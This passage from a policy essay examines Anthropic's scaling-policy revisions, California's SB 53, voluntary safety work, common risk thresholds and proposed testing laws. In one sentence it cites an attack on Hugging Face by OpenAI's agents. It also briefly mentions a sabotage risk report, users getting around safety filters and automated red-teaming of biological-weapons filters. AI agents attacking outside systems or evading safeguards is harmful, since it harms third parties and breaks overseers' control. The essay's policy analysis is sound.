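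Williams and Freund describe another reason Anthropic gave. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic faced this difficulty on February 10, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, while admitting that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required a detailed safety argument under the old policy, although Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

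Anthropic had made a similar change before the law, and in both cases it changed a commitment as it came close to having to meet it. In May 2025, the month it first used a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard in that set so that it no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

Fear of fines under SB 53 is a poor explanation for the February changes. If it had been the main cause, Anthropic would have had more reason to weaken the compliance framework, which it had written for the law, than a policy it had just placed outside the law. A $1 million fine would also have been minor for a company of its size.

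The law could still have contributed. Once California required a published framework, Anthropic may have felt less need to use its own policy to set an example. Anthropic also said it had borrowed the idea of public but non-binding goals partly from the transparency rules it had been promoting for legislation. The law covers every similar American developer, so its effect is hard to separate from that of competition.

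The law may have preserved some promises that Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy. In version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories, along with its references to cyberattacks. Two months earlier, it had included all of these in its compliance framework, probably because California's definition of catastrophic risk covers them. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tested for cyber capabilities after this change, but no longer promised safeguards in response to the results.

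#### Changes after February

Anthropic's later revisions were smaller, and at least one was stricter. On April 2, it clarified that its new threshold for automated AI research meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version would better match the danger.

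Critics of the February version questioned whether anyone could still rely on Anthropic's promises, more than they questioned the policy's details. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

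### Enforcing a vague promise

In December 2025, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic openly abandoned its own pledge to pause and published an explanation. A disclosure law can make such a change more visible, but doesn't make it illegal as long as companies choose their own commitments.

Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework under SB 53. If a company promised "robust" safeguards for a dangerous model, then released it with a filter that users soon got around, the company could argue that the filter was robust by the standards of the time. A regulator would have a much easier case if the company had promised that the filter would block 99 percent of attempts in a specified test.

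The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three leading developers have each "walked back or worked around" their safety commitments over the past two years. It adds that developers have allegedly reinterpreted their own requirements. ARI campaigns for government standards, so it has a reason to stress these failures, but Anthropic's own log supports part of the claim.

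The meaning of a company's promises matters less in Europe, where the regulator can run its own evaluations. But the regulator's August requests for information could help it learn what companies think their frameworks require. In Illinois, outside auditors will have to decide what the promises mean. Anthropic already has a third party check each year whether it has followed the main procedures in its voluntary policy.

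### Safety work that no law required

Some developers now let outsiders inspect their work much more closely than American law requires. Since mid-October 2026, six METR researchers have had roughly the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

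Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Dozens of employees had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to join them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident had caused the delay. Punto Informatico reports that the company had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, so it also had a commercial reason to fix its security before training a valuable new model.

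Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve later models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Competition may explain the difference, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, whereas a legal waiting period would delay its rivals too.

The risk reports are a less clear case of overcompliance. Williams and Freund think the reports' contents are broadly similar to what companies must send to California in summaries of catastrophic risk and what they are expected to provide under the European Code of Practice. Anthropic may have had to do much of the analysis anyway. But it publishes its reports, with some redactions, and explains why it decided to go ahead with a model.

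Anthropic's non-binding goals have also led to some real work. It aimed, by January 1, 2027, to be able to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, expected a reasonable chance of meeting it, and judged the result itself.

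Other delays were not voluntary. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Counting every delayed release as overcompliance would therefore overstate how much the companies did voluntarily.

#### Why developers did more

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as one reason a company might do more than the law requires. Anthropic has hired many people who were attracted by a particular safety practice. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after hearing it from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

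If this is right, companies would keep the main reward for exceeding a pass mark, as long as job candidates could still see which ones did. Candidates would see much less if the government published only a list of companies that had passed. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a safety practice partly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

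Developers may also be preparing for stricter laws. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps toward following rules that the company wants Congress to pass. In a voluntary agreement on superintelligence, the White House had encouraged companies to admit evaluators. A company that expects a requirement can gain by meeting it early, as refrigerator makers did when Energy Star announced a stricter standard. It can also use its experience to influence the details of the requirement.

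Fear of an accident may also motivate developers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. According to Outlook India, Amodei also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The lawsuits and bad publicity after a serious accident could cost a developer far more than a fine under SB 53.

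### What people expect from a common threshold

If developers keep changing their own thresholds, lawmakers could set one for all of them. Some supporters think this would stop companies from pressuring each other to lower their standards, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that developers with strong standards would lower them to the legal minimum.

#### One threshold for everyone

Anterola and colleagues argue that self-set thresholds are so hard to compare that a company can claim to be as careful as its rivals while using a weaker standard. Its rivals then face pressure to relax theirs. The researchers propose common minimum thresholds, measured the same way at every company, with each company free to adopt stricter ones.

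For cyberattacks, they would base the threshold on expected annual harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year multiplied by the success rate and the damage from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks in a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million.

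If the common threshold were $60 million, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards before offering this model to the public. It might not have to if limiting access to trusted customers cut the added harm to $40 million. A stricter developer could act at $30 million, but no developer could wait until $90 million. The threshold is a common trigger rather than a full pass mark, because it determines when a developer must act but not how good its safeguards must be.

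The calculation depends on uncertain figures. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other figures themselves to illustrate the method. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any common threshold yet.

Their argument that a common threshold would stop a race to the bottom also rests mainly on reasoning about competition. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge partly supports this argument, since the company blamed competitors that would not pause. But the researchers do not test whether a developer that now acts at $30 million would wait until $60 million if the law allowed it.

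ARI goes further and wants the government to set mandatory safety standards. Developers would have to pass a substantive evaluation before releasing a model, and the government could restrict or pause a model that posed a serious danger. Meeting the standards would give companies no protection from lawsuits. ARI points out that no current American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

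#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei made a similar proposal on November 30, 2026. Under it, government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the most advanced models. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. The other parts are risk assessments, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period before a model helps build its successor.

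A year earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress for "flexible, lightweight requirements" based on disclosure. Its new position fits the model by Laufer and colleagues, in which companies may welcome regulation because it makes everyone's promises binding. A less generous explanation is that the rules could burden Anthropic's competitors more, since Anthropic already does some of what Amodei proposes.

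In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to set stricter ones, and that complying with them should not protect a company from liability. A ban on stricter state rules or a legal defence for companies that comply could turn the minimum into a maximum. Ruling out that defence would address the concern about it in Shavell's model, except for harms too large for a company to pay for.

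Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. In their view, passing a test, however strict, should not entitle a company to build such a system.

#### Independent testing in Massachusetts

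A Massachusetts economic development bill comes closest to creating a new testing requirement in the United States. The state Senate passed its version on July 23, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). The AI provision would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

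Developers tested every four months would have less chance to relax between tests than American chicken plants once had. The provision sets no pass mark, but lawmakers could learn from the results what scores developers already achieve, which would help them avoid setting a pass mark far below current practice.

OpenAI objected that the proposal could cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The provision may also never become law. The House version has no rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill will lapse if they don't agree by the end of the session on January 5, 2027.

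#### The fear of a fixed standard

Others worry that any standard written into law would soon be out of date. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) writes that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report supports California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims.

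Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy organisation Fathom, told Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." He would rather have independent verifiers compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes. Developers would probably prefer the most lenient verifier, so the government would have to hold verifiers responsible when a model they approved caused harm.

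Anthropic's models now pass the quick biology tests, so a law that required developers to use those tests would already need revision. This supports the concern that standards set in law can become outdated.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on a trend instead of a fixed score: measure how quickly AI capabilities normally improve, then check whether a new model breaks that trend. Regulators could update the measurements as older benchmarks become too easy. Automated AI research was the only one of the three areas they studied where they found a common threshold that already covered the language used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
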